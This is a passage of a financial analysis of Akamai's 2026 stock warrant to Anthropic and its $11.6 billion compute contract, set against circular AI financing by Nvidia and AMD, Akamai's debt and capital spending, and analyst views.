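1. The supplier is funding demand for its own product.
2. Its reported revenue therefore overstates how much customers would buy with money from elsewhere.
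3. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment, and the losses spread to other companies linked to either of them.

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". The claim is most plausible when the supplier invests more as the customer takes more of its product, as in Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI and AMD's agreement with Anthropic. It is less plausible if the customer could easily have raised the money elsewhere.

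Anthropic probably could have paid for its computing without its suppliers' money. Its public offering raised about $81 billion, and suppliers bought only about a quarter of the stock sold, at the same $83 a share as everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that even before the offering Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. It is hard to argue that a company with so much unspent cash ordered computing only because its suppliers paid for it.

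The charge of circular financing fits OpenAI better. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. The size of Nvidia's credit support also suggests that lenders might not have financed the Ohio campus on the same terms without it.

**Overstated revenue.** A supplier that pays a fair price for its customer's shares doesn't subtract the investment from its sales, because it received an asset in return. Its revenue is correct under the accounting rules, but investors could be misled if they treat it as a measure of independent demand. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group raised this concern with Fortune, asking, "Is this demand real?"

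Nvidia's revenue in the second and third quarters of its 2026–27 financial year was $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion, or $212 billion together. If all of the $58.1 billion it spent on stock over nine months had come back as chip orders, those orders would have made up 27% of sales in these two quarters, and a smaller share of all three quarters' sales. The true share must be lower, since some of the money went to companies that don't buy Nvidia's chips. This rough upper limit leaves out sales that depend on Nvidia's guarantees, which could matter more than the stock purchases.

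Kisner called Nvidia "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Amazon is similarly exposed. In the second quarter of 2026, it reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic, and $27.5 billion of operating income. A fall in Anthropic's value would reduce Amazon's reported profit even if Anthropic did not cut its cloud spending.

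The Bank of England raised this concern in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, describing the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It argued that this financing was deepening connections across the global financial system, making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank also credited AI investment with supporting global growth, and said that spillovers across markets had so far been limited.

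The Bank of England's concern extends well beyond suppliers' shareholdings, particularly to borrowing. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. It also estimated these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure counts existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and isn't a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

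On 4 December 2026, AI-related shares fell after reports that OpenAI was behind its sales target and that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late. Nvidia and AMD each lost about 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents computing to OpenAI, lost 12%. OpenAI's warrant for AMD stock therefore lost value on the same day as the bad news about OpenAI's sales. But these falls are weak evidence that ownership ties spread the losses, because investors may have become less optimistic about AI in general. Deutscher reports that shares in Anthropic, which has ownership ties to many of these suppliers, rose 4%.

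The US securities regulator's inquiry into Nvidia's accounting does not yet support the charge either. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry was at an early stage in November and its precise focus was unknown.

### The defence of vendor finance

Vendor finance, in which a seller helps its customers pay, is much older than AI. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft manufacturers sometimes finance airlines. The seller often understands the customer's business better than a bank does, and may be able to resell the product if the customer stops paying. A sale financed this way is real if the customer has a use for the product and can repay the money from its earnings.

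Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in 2026, defended its support for customers' data centers by telling analysts that Nvidia looks closely at a company's strength and plans before it helps with the financing. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had stressed that all the leading AI developers use Nvidia's chips: "We run them all." Nvidia has little need to pay anyone to order its chips if customers already want more than it can make.

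Vendor finance can go wrong, as it did for the telecoms equipment maker Lucent. Around 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, much of it for young network companies that were building far more capacity than anyone would pay for. These companies had too little revenue to pay for what they had bought, and several collapsed when investors stopped funding them, leaving Lucent with bad loans and fewer orders.

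Anthropic is in a stronger position than they were. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. Lichtenberg estimates that two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google, had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on the $51 billion they invested in it, so the investments didn't need to generate any computing orders to pay off. But Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, far more than it could pay from its current revenue, so it will have to keep growing quickly or keep raising money to meet them.

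### Tracing the cash between Akamai and Anthropic

The Akamai warrant works differently from all these investments, as the payments show.

| When | Who pays | Who receives | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, when Akamai issues the warrant | Nobody | Nobody | $0 |
| Mostly before service begins | Akamai | Equipment makers and other suppliers | About $5.5 billion |
| From about late 2027 | Anthropic | Akamai | $11.6 billion over seven years |
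| By September 2033, if Anthropic exercises | Anthropic | Akamai | Up to $862 million |
| Later, if Anthropic sells the shares | Other investors | Anthropic | The market price at the time |

Akamai would pay Anthropic cash only in unusual cases, such as a dividend on shares Anthropic had already bought under the warrant. If Anthropic made all the further purchases and exercised the full warrant, it would pay Akamai about $21.5 billion.

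The claim that the supplier funds its customer's demand doesn't fit Akamai's deal with Anthropic well. Anthropic can't spend an unexercised warrant on computing, and it must pay $111.33 in cash for each share. AMD's penny warrants come closer to funding demand, because OpenAI could exercise a vested part for almost nothing, sell the shares and use the money to buy more AMD chips.

Cash moves only from Anthropic to Akamai, so any argument that the warrant is circular financing has to be based on ownership or value. Under a broad definition, an arrangement is circular if a customer may own part of its supplier. One could also argue that Akamai has given Anthropic something worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is economically similar to refunding part of the price.

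That second argument has some merit, but the sums are small. At the 24 September share price, the first tranche was worth an estimated 1.4% of the contract that comes with it, compared with 27% for Google's investment in Anthropic. A 1.4% discount might help Akamai win an order away from another cloud company, but it is unlikely to have persuaded Anthropic to buy computing it didn't need.

Money could also return to its source by a longer route. AMD, Nvidia and Micron have bought Anthropic stock, Anthropic will pay Akamai, and Akamai is buying processors and memory that may come from some of the same companies. Nobody can trace individual dollars through a company's bank account, but AMD's $2.5 billion was only about 2% of the $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its listing and the private sale. Anthropic could also pay Akamai from customer revenue, since the expected $1.7 billion a year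 is about 2.5% of that revenue at its third-quarter rate. This loop would exist even without the warrant, because it depends on who invests in Anthropic and whom Akamai buys from.

The claim about overstated revenue doesn't fit this deal well either, because Akamai should deduct the warrant's value from the revenue it reports. The $11.6 billion headline figure leaves out this deduction, so it slightly overstates what Akamai is getting for its computing, but that is weak evidence about whether the demand is real.

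The warrant ties the two companies' fortunes more closely together, mainly by giving Anthropic an interest in Akamai's share price, which Anthropic's own decisions can move. A large new order from Anthropic could raise the share price, which would make the warrant more valuable and lower the effective cost of Anthropic's computing. A cancelled project would have the opposite effect.

Akamai's warrant would spread losses much less than Nvidia's investments would. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose a customer, the $30 billion it paid for stock and possibly more under its guarantees. If Akamai failed, Anthropic would lose a supplier and a warrant for which it had paid no cash. The warrant was worth an estimated $244 million on 9 November 2026, about 0.2% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand before its listing. If Anthropic failed, Akamai could lose money on the computing contract, but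 the warrant would not add to that loss because it gives Akamai no stake in Anthropic.

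## What the warrant and the contract mean for Akamai

Akamai must spend about $5.5 billion on equipment before Anthropic's $11.6 billion order can bring in its full revenue. The warrant's first tranche, which comes with that order, was worth an estimated $166 million at the close on 24 September 2026, or 3% of the equipment cost. Akamai's shareholders therefore have far more at stake in whether Akamai can fund and complete the construction, and whether Anthropic remains a customer, than in the dilution from the warrant.

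### Paying for the equipment first

Akamai's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived equipment such as servers and memory, was $464 million in the third quarter of 2026, which was 41% of revenue. For the fourth quarter, Lincoln reports a forecast of $2.445 billion to $2.645 billion, more than twice the revenue Akamai expects for that quarter. About $1.7 billion of that spending is to buy memory and other critical components for the Anthropic contract.

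The $1.7 billion is probably an early part of the $5.5 billion. Akamai has also authorised Jabil, which makes electronics for other companies, to buy about $1.7 billion of memory. The two sums may cover the same memory, but Akamai doesn't reconcile them in its filings, so adding them could count it twice.

Buying components early mainly secures Akamai's supply, since the contract already lets it charge more if components it hasn't ordered become more expensive. But the money it spends earns nothing until service begins. At 4% interest, holding $1.7 billion of components for a year costs $68 million, nearly three times what the first tranche should take off Akamai's revenue in a full year.

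The whole $5.5 billion is about half of Akamai's stock market value on 5 November, which Wallace gives as $11.19 billion. To see how long Akamai needs to earn it back, one can use the margins that management expects on this year's large cloud contracts once they are fully under way:

- An adjusted EBITDA margin of about 75%. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the cost of the equipment.
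- An adjusted operating margin of about 30%. This includes depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over the years of its use.

The gap between the two is 45% of revenue, or $5.2 billion on $11.6 billion. That is close to the cost of the equipment, so the 30% margin seems to assume that Akamai writes off nearly all of the equipment during the contract. Anything the equipment earns after that would be extra.

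If Anthropic pays $11.6 billion evenly over seven years, Akamai receives $1.66 billion a year and keeps about $1.24 billion before tax and equipment costs. At that rate, it would need almost four and a half years to recover $5.5 billion. If Anthropic used one of its termination rights after three years, Akamai would be about $1.8 billion short. It could rent the machines to other customers, but replacing more than $400 million a quarter could take years, since its entire cloud infrastructure business brought in only $109 million in the third quarter.

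### A 13% return, if the work is on time

Management expects this year's large contracts to earn an after-tax internal rate of return of about 13%. This is the yearly growth rate that would turn the money spent on a project into the payments it produces, given when each payment arrives. If Akamai spends $100 and gets $113 back a year later, the rate is 13%, but if the $113 takes two years to arrive, the rate is 6.3%.

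A simple model of Akamai's return on the September order assumes that the company pays the full $5.5 billion on the day service begins, receives equal payments at the end of each of seven years, earns the margins above and pays tax at its adjusted rate of 19%.

| Case | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 10.5% |
| The same, with the first tranche counted as a $166 million upfront cost | 9.6% |
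| Service starts a year after Akamai pays for the equipment | About 8% |
| Anthropic leaves after five years and the equipment is then worthless | About 1.5% |

The first result is lower than management's 13%, which covers all the large contracts. Management may also be assuming staged payments for equipment, earlier tax deductions or use of the machines after the seven years. The differences between the cases are more useful than the exact percentages. The warrant lowers Akamai's return by about one percentage point, a year's delay lowers it by more than two, and an early exit removes nearly all of it.

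Ed McGowan, the chief financial officer, said many other large deals under discussion offer significantly higher returns because those customers would buy less or commit for a shorter time. So Anthropic seems to have received a volume discount in addition to the warrant.

### Debt, cash and the next two years

Akamai borrowed much of the money before it signed the September order. On 19 May, twelve days after it disclosed its first Anthropic contract, Akamai (2026) priced $3 billion of convertible notes, up from a planned $2.6 billion, with half due in 2030 and half in 2032. The buyers could take another $500 million and apparently did, since Akamai's cash flow statement shows net proceeds of $3.45 billion. Akamai said it would use most of the money for its cloud expansion and general corporate purposes.

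The notes pay no regular interest. Investors accept this because they gain if Akamai's shares rise above the conversion price, which is $201.41 for the 2030 notes and $190.81 for the 2032 notes. Those prices were 42.5% and 35% above the market price on the day. If the shares stay below them, Akamai still has to repay the notes in cash, so the notes are a heavier obligation than Anthropic's warrant.

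On 30 June, Akamai had $4.62 billion of cash and marketable securities, against $7.56 billion of convertible debt. It must repay $1.15 billion of that debt in 2027. A rough sum shows how far the cash would go:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities on 30 June 2026 | $4.6 billion |
| Cash from operations in the second half, at the first-half rate | + $0.6 billion |
| Capital expenditure in the second half, at the middle of the forecast | − $3.0 billion |
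| Convertible notes due in 2027 | − $1.15 billion |
| Left over | About $1.1 billion |

Akamai could still have to pay for up to $3.8 billion of the Anthropic equipment at that point, if the $1.7 billion of components is part of the $5.5 billion total. Its operations generated cash at a rate of about $1.3 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Unless that rises quickly or Anthropic pays in advance, Akamai will probably have to borrow again. According to Lincoln, however, the company plans to rely mainly on existing cash and operating cash flow through 2028, possibly supplemented by other financing.

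Akamai's leverage limit, the cap on its debt relative to its earnings, is now higher, so it can borrow more and may need to. At the end of June, its convertible debt was about 4.5 times its annualized second-quarter adjusted EBITDA, or 1.8 times after subtracting its cash and securities from the debt.

### Dependence on one customer

By early August, Akamai had signed more than $2.8 billion of multi-year cloud contracts in 2026, including Anthropic's $1.8 billion order from May. The September order takes the total to about $14.4 billion, and Anthropic accounts for $13.4 billion of it, or 93%. Most of the remaining $1 billion comes from a US technology company that committed more than $600 million over four years to develop robots. The other customers account for roughly $400 million.

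Anthropic's share of the contracts' yearly revenue is almost as high. Akamai expects the contracts to bring in about $2.2 billion a year by the end of 2028, and Anthropic's two orders should supply nearly $2 billion of that. Anthropic would then provide roughly a quarter of Akamai's total revenue.

The warrant gives Anthropic, already Akamai's largest cloud customer, a reason to buy more. If Anthropic placed all $9 billion of further orders and Akamai signed nobody else, Anthropic's share of these commitments would rise from 93% to 96%. Akamai can limit its dependence on Anthropic by winning other customers, and it plans to keep capacity available for deals of several hundred million dollars. It would need nine or ten contracts the size of the robotics deal to bring Anthropic's share down to two thirds.

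### The third quarter and the forecasts

Akamai's results for the third quarter, which it published on 5 November, contained almost nothing from the September order.

| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Security | $622 million | +9% |
| Delivery and other cloud applications | $391 million | −3% |
| Cloud infrastructure | $109 million | +34% |
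| Total | $1.122 billion | +6% |

Adjusted earnings were $1.77 a share, better than the $1.67 analysts expected but down from $1.86 a year earlier. Akamai forecast $1.50 to $1.70 for the fourth quarter. Akamai is incurring costs for new data centers before they bring in revenue, and McGowan expects the adjusted operating margin to reach its low point in the first half of 2027, about one percentage point below its current 25%. He also expects lease accounting to lower the margin by another one or two points next year, without affecting cash.

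Management expects growth to accelerate sharply in 2027 and 2028. It forecasts 2027 cloud infrastructure revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, more than double this year's, and total revenue growth of 17% to 22%, which would bring total revenue to between $5.2 billion and $5.4 billion. To reach its forecast of more than $7 billion in 2028, Akamai would then have to add at least $1.6 billion in a single year.

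Much of this depends on the second half of 2027. McGowan expects only 25% to 30% of that year's cloud infrastructure revenue in the first half, which leaves about $840 million to $900 million for the second half at the midpoint of the forecast. At its third-quarter rate, the business would bring in $218 million of revenue in half a year. The large contracts from before September should add at most about $250 million. Ordinary growth may supply some of the rest, but Akamai probably also needs the Anthropic order to start on time to meet the forecast.

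Akamai has already missed dates on two cloud contracts much smaller than the one it now has to deliver. The delays pushed only $30 million of revenue into 2027, close to the $35 million that Akamai has cut from the midpoint of its 2026 revenue forecast since August. Tom Leighton, the chief executive, compared the delays to the small jobs left at the end of a construction project. Management says the problems are resolved, the customers will still pay the full contract value and Akamai owes no penalties.

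### Why the shares rose and fell

| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May, close | $141.34 | Akamai priced its convertible notes |
| 7 August, close | $110.50 | Second-quarter results the day before |
| 24 September, close | $110.40 | Akamai announced the Anthropic order that evening |
| 25 September, an executive's sale | $125.62 | First trading day after the announcement |
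| 4 November, close | $85.93 | The day before third-quarter results |
| 5 November | $77.84 | Stocks fell widely, before Akamai's results |
| 6 November, close | $83.09 | First trading day after the results |
| 9 November, close | $80.29 | Baird cut its price target |
| 4 December | $101.44 | HSBC recommended buying the shares |

Akamai's shares had been weak before the September deal. They fell 7.4% on 7 August, which StockStory's *Why Akamai (AKAM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026) attributes to a disappointing forecast and a drop in operating margin from 14.5% to 7.3%. The Anthropic order plainly caused the jump in September. *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the shares rose 15% the next morning, while those of two other cloud companies, CoreWeave and Cloudflare, barely moved.

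The later fall, of 32% between 25 September and 4 November, is harder to explain. It came before Akamai had published its third-quarter results, and no event at the company clearly accounts for it. Similar companies also fell. On 30 October, Cloudflare, which competes with Akamai in delivery and security, lost 12% and CoreWeave lost 11%. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, links that day's falls to surprising signals from Microsoft and Alphabet about their spending. Fastly, another delivery rival, had dropped 41% in a month by 5 November despite beating estimates and raising its forecast. Moadel (2026), in *Fastly Just Dropped 41% in a Month*, lists Fastly's growing dependence on a few customers among its problems. Investors may have had the same worry about Akamai, but the evidence is indirect.

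Akamai's shares fell 9.4% on 5 November, a bad day for the whole market, with the Nasdaq 100 index down more than 5%. They then rose 7% the day after the results, so the results don't seem to have alarmed investors. On 9 November they fell 3.4% after Baird lowered its price target, closing at $80.29 according to AktienCheck's *Akamai Aktie*.

By 4 December the price had recovered to $101.44, 26% above that close. 4investors' *Akamai Aktie* (2026) reports that HSBC had raised its rating from hold to buy. HSBC argues that AI models are becoming so good at hard mathematics that they threaten existing encryption, which could force companies and governments to spend heavily on security. This argument has little to do with the Anthropic contract. The $101.44 price appeared before US markets opened that day, so the stock may have made much of its recovery before the upgrade. The warrant still had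 no intrinsic value, but its estimated fair value was back to about $355 million.

The warrant probably did not cause the autumn fall in Akamai's shares. Investors learned about it on the evening the shares jumped. Exercising it in full would reduce other shareholders' portion of Akamai by about 5%, while the shares fell 38% between 25 September and 5 November. That dilution also became less likely as the price fell.

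### The warrant beside Akamai's buybacks

In the second quarter, Akamai bought back 3,046,290 shares at an average of $134.54, for about $410 million. The warrant's first tranche covers 3,096,408 shares, so buybacks of that size would almost offset its dilution in one quarter. Offsetting the full warrant would take about two and a half such quarters.

Akamai linked most of that quarter's buyback to the convertible notes. It planned to spend about $350 million of the notes' proceeds buying shares from the notes' purchasers at $141.34 each. Companies often do this because many buyers of convertible notes sell the company's shares at the same time to reduce their risk, which can push the share price down. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that management thought the shares were cheap.

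The price Akamai pays to buy back shares matters as much as the number it buys. If it issued the first tranche to Anthropic at $111.33 a share and bought the same number back at $134.54, it would lose $72 million. The second-quarter buyback has also proved expensive so far, since Akamai could have bought those shares for about $309 million at the 4 December price, $101 million less than it paid. That difference is more than half of the first tranche's estimated value at the September close.

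Akamai may not be able to keep buying at this pace while it pays for servers and repays the 2027 notes. Anthropic would pay $345 million in cash to exercise the first tranche of its warrant, which would help, but it would do so only if the shares had risen above $111.33.

### Analysts on both sides

Most analysts covering Akamai still recommended buying its shares in November. On 4 November, thirteen of the 24 advised buying, nine holding and two selling (Garza, 2026, *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Has Consensus Target Price of $146.00*). Five days later, Kearing counted one more buy recommendation, but the average target price had fallen to $137.82.

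The table lists some analysts' price targets, including those reported in *Akamai Technologies’ (AKAM) “Buy” Rating Reiterated at DA Davidson* (Rich, 2026) and *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price Target Lowered at KeyCorp* (Ryder, 2026). "Overweight" and "outperform" are favourable ratings, and "neutral" is close to "hold".

| Broker | Date in 2026 | Rating | Price target |
|---|---|---|---|
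| DA Davidson | 25 September | Buy | $185 |
| JPMorgan | 25 September | Neutral | Raised from $158 to $167 |
| Piper Sandler | 21 October | Overweight | Cut from $158 to $120 |
| KeyCorp | 6 November | Overweight | Cut from $195 to $175 |
| Evercore | 6 November | Outperform | $150 |
| Scotiabank | 6 November | Outperform | Cut from $180 to $120 |
| Baird | 9 November | Neutral | Cut from $140 to $92 |
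| HSBC | 4 December | Buy, up from hold | Raised from $91 to $163 |

KeyCorp and Baird published their November price targets three days apart, after the same results, and KeyCorp's was 90% higher. The gap is easier to understand given how heavily Akamai's forecasts depend on contracts it has yet to deliver. Someone who believes the $7 billion revenue forecast for 2028 will value Akamai as a growing cloud business, while a skeptic will see a company with 6% growth, falling adjusted earnings per share and a large equipment bill. The warrant makes little difference to either view.

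### Why pay in shares instead of cutting the price

Akamai could have given Anthropic roughly the same benefit, without issuing new shares, by charging $166 million less for the initial order. It hasn't explained its choice in detail, but it had several possible reasons.

The warrant, unlike a price cut, costs shareholders nothing if the shares do badly. That suits a company taking on debt and equipment for one customer. Ignoring interest, the first tranche would cost shareholders more than the price cut only if Anthropic exercised it when the shares were above about $165, almost exactly their highest price in the year to early November.

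The warrant may also protect Akamai's prices. If Akamai had instead given Anthropic a discount per processor, other large customers who learned of it could have asked for the same rate, and McGowan expects higher returns from many of their deals. A smaller company can't as easily demand a warrant over 5% of Akamai. The argument has limits, because customers know that a buyer of Anthropic's size gets special terms, and Akamai could have kept a discount confidential.

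A less flattering explanation is that Akamai may leave the warrant's cost out of its adjusted figures, which would make the adjusted margin on the contract look better than an equally valuable price cut would.

Encouraging future orders explains the vesting schedule, but it is a weaker reason for choosing equity. Akamai could have promised lower prices on each further $3 billion of orders, and that discount would have kept its value when the shares fell.

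Management's confidence in the contract also counts against paying in equity. If Leighton and McGowan believed the contract would make Akamai much more valuable, a fixed price cut would have been cheaper for existing shareholders than giving up a share of the gains. At $250 a share, the first tranche alone would cost shareholders about $429 million, more than two and a half times the price cut. Akamai may have accepted the possibility of a higher cost because Anthropic wanted to share in any rise in the stock that its order could cause, and because losing an $11.6 billion contract would have cost more.

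## What the warrant means for Anthropic

The warrant could take a few percent off Anthropic's computing bill if Akamai's shares do well, and it gives Anthropic little else. At the share price of 9 November 2026, the Black-Scholes estimate for the whole warrant was $244 million, about equal to Anthropic's revenue for every 32 hours of the third quarter.

In principle, the warrant might lower the effective price of Anthropic's computing, give Anthropic part of the gain that its orders bring to Akamai's shareholders, help it secure capacity through a closer relationship, or give it influence over Akamai.

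### A lower price for computing

Any profit Anthropic makes on the warrant works like a delayed rebate on what it pays Akamai. The last two columns assume that Anthropic commits the further $9 billion, which would bring the total to $20.6 billion.

| Akamai share price at exercise | Profit on the first tranche | Percentage of $11.6 billion | Profit on the whole warrant | Percentage of $20.6 billion |
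|---|---|---|---|---|
| $111.33 or less | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| $150 | $120 million | 1.0% | $299 million | 1.5% |
| $222.66 (twice the exercise price) | $345 million | 3.0% | $862 million | 4.2% |
| $333.99 (three times) | $689 million | 5.9% | $1,724 million | 8.4% |

Akamai's shares would have to reach about $486, six times their price on 9 November, for the first tranche to cut the cost of the initial order by 10%.

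The rebate would also come late, since Anthropic would normally do best to hold the warrant until close to September 2033, so Anthropic can't rely on the money when it sets its own prices. An ordinary price cut of the same estimated value would have lowered every bill. But Anthropic had so much cash that it could easily afford to swap a small certain saving for a larger uncertain one.

### A share in the gain from its own orders

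Akamai's existing shareholders got nearly all the benefit of Anthropic's business. The jump in Akamai's shares on the evening of the September announcement added about $2.7 billion to its market value. The estimated value of the whole warrant rose by $116 million, or about 4% of that gain. Counting only the first tranche, Anthropic gained $46 million, or less than 2%.

Anthropic then lost its part of the gain when Akamai's shares fell in the autumn. A warrant on a company's stock is a poor way to capture the value of one contract, because the share price also depends on everything else that affects the company.

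Even so, Anthropic had few better ways to share in the gain. Buying Akamai shares on the market just before the announcement might have broken insider-trading law, because the order was also Akamai's confidential information. Selling shares later could raise the same problem. Anthropic will often know before other investors that it is about to expand or end an order, and it may have to wait until that news is public before it sells.

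### Securing capacity

Anthropic has good reason to want dependable suppliers. The industry analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey counted limits of every kind, including the allowances in customers' plans, so it is only indirect evidence of a computing shortage and doesn't show whether CPUs in particular were scarce.

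Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". Akamai is a useful additional supplier because it has no rival to Claude that would need the same machines.

However, Anthropic would have that benefit from the contract even without the warrant. The reported terms of the warrant give Anthropic no right to extra capacity and no priority over other customers. Akamai can still refuse any expansion.

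The warrant gives Anthropic a reason to prefer Akamai, but the later tranches may put Anthropic at a slight disadvantage in a shortage. Suppose Akamai has room for one more $3 billion order, and Anthropic and another customer offer the same price. If it sold to Anthropic, Akamai would also have to give it a tranche worth tens of millions of dollars, while the other customer would get no shares. Akamai would therefore earn more by choosing the other customer, unless it valued Anthropic's future business enough to make up the difference.

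### Influence over Akamai

Anthropic will have almost no vote at Akamai however much of the warrant it exercises, because the Series B shares are non-voting while it holds them. The size of its orders gives it much more influence, and would even if it owned no shares. The Next Web put the May contract alone at about $257 million a year, compared with $314 million of revenue for Akamai's whole cloud infrastructure business in 2025. By the end of 2028, Anthropic's orders should supply roughly a quarter of Akamai's total revenue.

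Anthropic's influence over Akamai is limited because it can end the contract only in specified circumstances. It has the most bargaining power when Akamai wants another order or a renewal, but even then Anthropic would need time to move its software elsewhere.

Anthropic's right to leave if a direct competitor takes control of Akamai could affect who buys the company. A rival AI developer would risk losing a quarter of Akamai's revenue soon after the purchase. A 5% vote would be a much weaker defence, since the owners of the other 95% could still accept a good offer.

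Customers have worried about a supplier being taken over before. When Oracle made a hostile bid for the business software company PeopleSoft in 2003, PeopleSoft promised its customers refunds if a buyer cut back support for its products. Anthropic's contract protects it against a change of owner at Akamai.

### Research on customers that own shares in suppliers

Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) studied why a customer might want a stake in its supplier. In *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, they checked more than 10,000 customer–supplier relationships for cases where the customer owned equity in the supplier, then examined what distinguished those cases, how large the stakes were and how long the relationships lasted.

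They found that two kinds of problem helped explain the stakes:

- **Incomplete contracts.** No contract can cover everything that might happen. If a supplier has to build something specialised for one customer, each may fear that the other will exploit a gap in the terms. Owning shares gives the customer a reason to treat the supplier fairly.
- **Difficulty raising money.** A supplier may have a good project that outside investors won't fund cheaply. A customer that understands the project can buy new shares and provide the cash.

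The variation in the size of the stakes suggested that there is a limit to how much of a supplier a customer should own. Relationships with equity ownership also lasted significantly longer than others, though this may be because companies are more likely to buy shares in a partner they already expect to keep.

Akamai and Anthropic do face the first problem. Over seven years they will have to settle questions that nobody can fully specify now, such as when to replace old processors. But the warrant does little to align their interests. If Anthropic pressed Akamai into a concession worth $100 million, the estimated value of the whole warrant would fall by less than $4 million at the 9 November share price. A customer that owned half of its supplier would lose about $50 million on its stake from the same concession.

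The warrant doesn't solve the second problem either. Fee and colleagues studied customers that owned equity, but Anthropic has paid nothing for its option and owns no Akamai shares yet. Any cash Akamai received from the warrant would come too late to pay for most of the equipment, and only after its shares had risen, when it could raise money elsewhere more easily.

*Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (Allen and Phillips, 2000) examined companies in which another corporation held a large, long-term block of shares. Share prices, investment and operating profitability rose most when the two companies also had an alliance, a joint venture or another trading relationship, especially in industries that spend heavily on research. This fits the idea that equity and trade can work well together, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would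 have come from trade alone.

Anthropic's non-voting option therefore resembles the stakes in both studies only in giving the customer some interest in the supplier's success. The finding about longer relationships is weak evidence that Anthropic will stay with Akamai, because the contract already runs for seven years.

### Would a tranche sway a $3 billion order?

The table compares a further $3 billion order with the estimated value of the tranche it would earn, again assuming 40% volatility and a 4% interest rate.

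| Date in 2026 | Akamai share price | Estimated value of one later tranche | Percentage of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September, close | $110.40 | $83 million | 2.8% |
| 5 November | $77.84 | $45 million | 1.5% |
| 9 November | $81.34 | $49 million | 1.6% |
| 4 December | $101.44 | $71 million | 2.4% |

These percentages slightly understate the incentive, because Anthropic would receive the tranche on signing but pay the $3 billion over many years. Adjusting for the delay at 4% interest raises the September figure from 2.8% to a little over 3%.

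A saving of this size could decide between two nearly identical offers, but probably not much more.

Faster delivery could easily matter more to Anthropic than the warrant. Forlini reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. A $3 billion order spread over seven years provides about $36 million of computing a month. If that computing were as productive as the average, a supplier that could start two months sooner would bring Anthropic about $71 million after computing costs, which is more than a tranche was worth on 9 November.

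The incentive is stronger for an order just short of the threshold. At the September close, raising a $2.9 billion order to $3 billion would have earned Anthropic a tranche worth $83 million, so the extra $100 million of computing would in effect have cost it $17 million. At the 9 November share price, the net cost would have been $51 million.

The incentive could also change considerably before Anthropic places its next order. In January 2029 the warrant would have less than five years left. If Akamai's shares were still at $81.34, a tranche would be worth about $37 million, or 1.2% of the order. At $200 a share it would be worth $184 million, or 6.1%, enough to influence a negotiation. So the warrant gives Anthropic the strongest incentive to order when Akamai is already doing well and probably has other customers competing for its capacity.

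### The size of Anthropic's other commitments

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because writers use different versions of the prospectus and count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing from the October filing, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini gets $542 billion to $567 billion from the same filing. Patience gives roughly $895 billion from the amended November filing, with $70 billion due within 12 months.

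The $11.6 billion order with Akamai equals 1.3% of the November total, or 1.5% with the May contract included. Even if Anthropic made every optional purchase, the share would be only 2.5%.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Compared with the $13.4 billion committed to Akamai |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 9 times as large |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | 9 times |
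| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 8 times |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 3.3 times |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | 2.6 times |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | 2.2 times |

Akamai may matter more to Anthropic than its small percentage suggests, because a shortage of CPUs could leave much more expensive accelerators waiting.

The warrant is also small beside the financing Anthropic gets from other suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom can finance Anthropic's chip rent. Interest accumulates at 9% a year, and Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash as it falls due. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion, a rate one percentage point lower would save it $420 million in the first year, slightly more than the whole Akamai warrant was worth at the September close.

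### Anthropic's listing and what its prospectus leaves out

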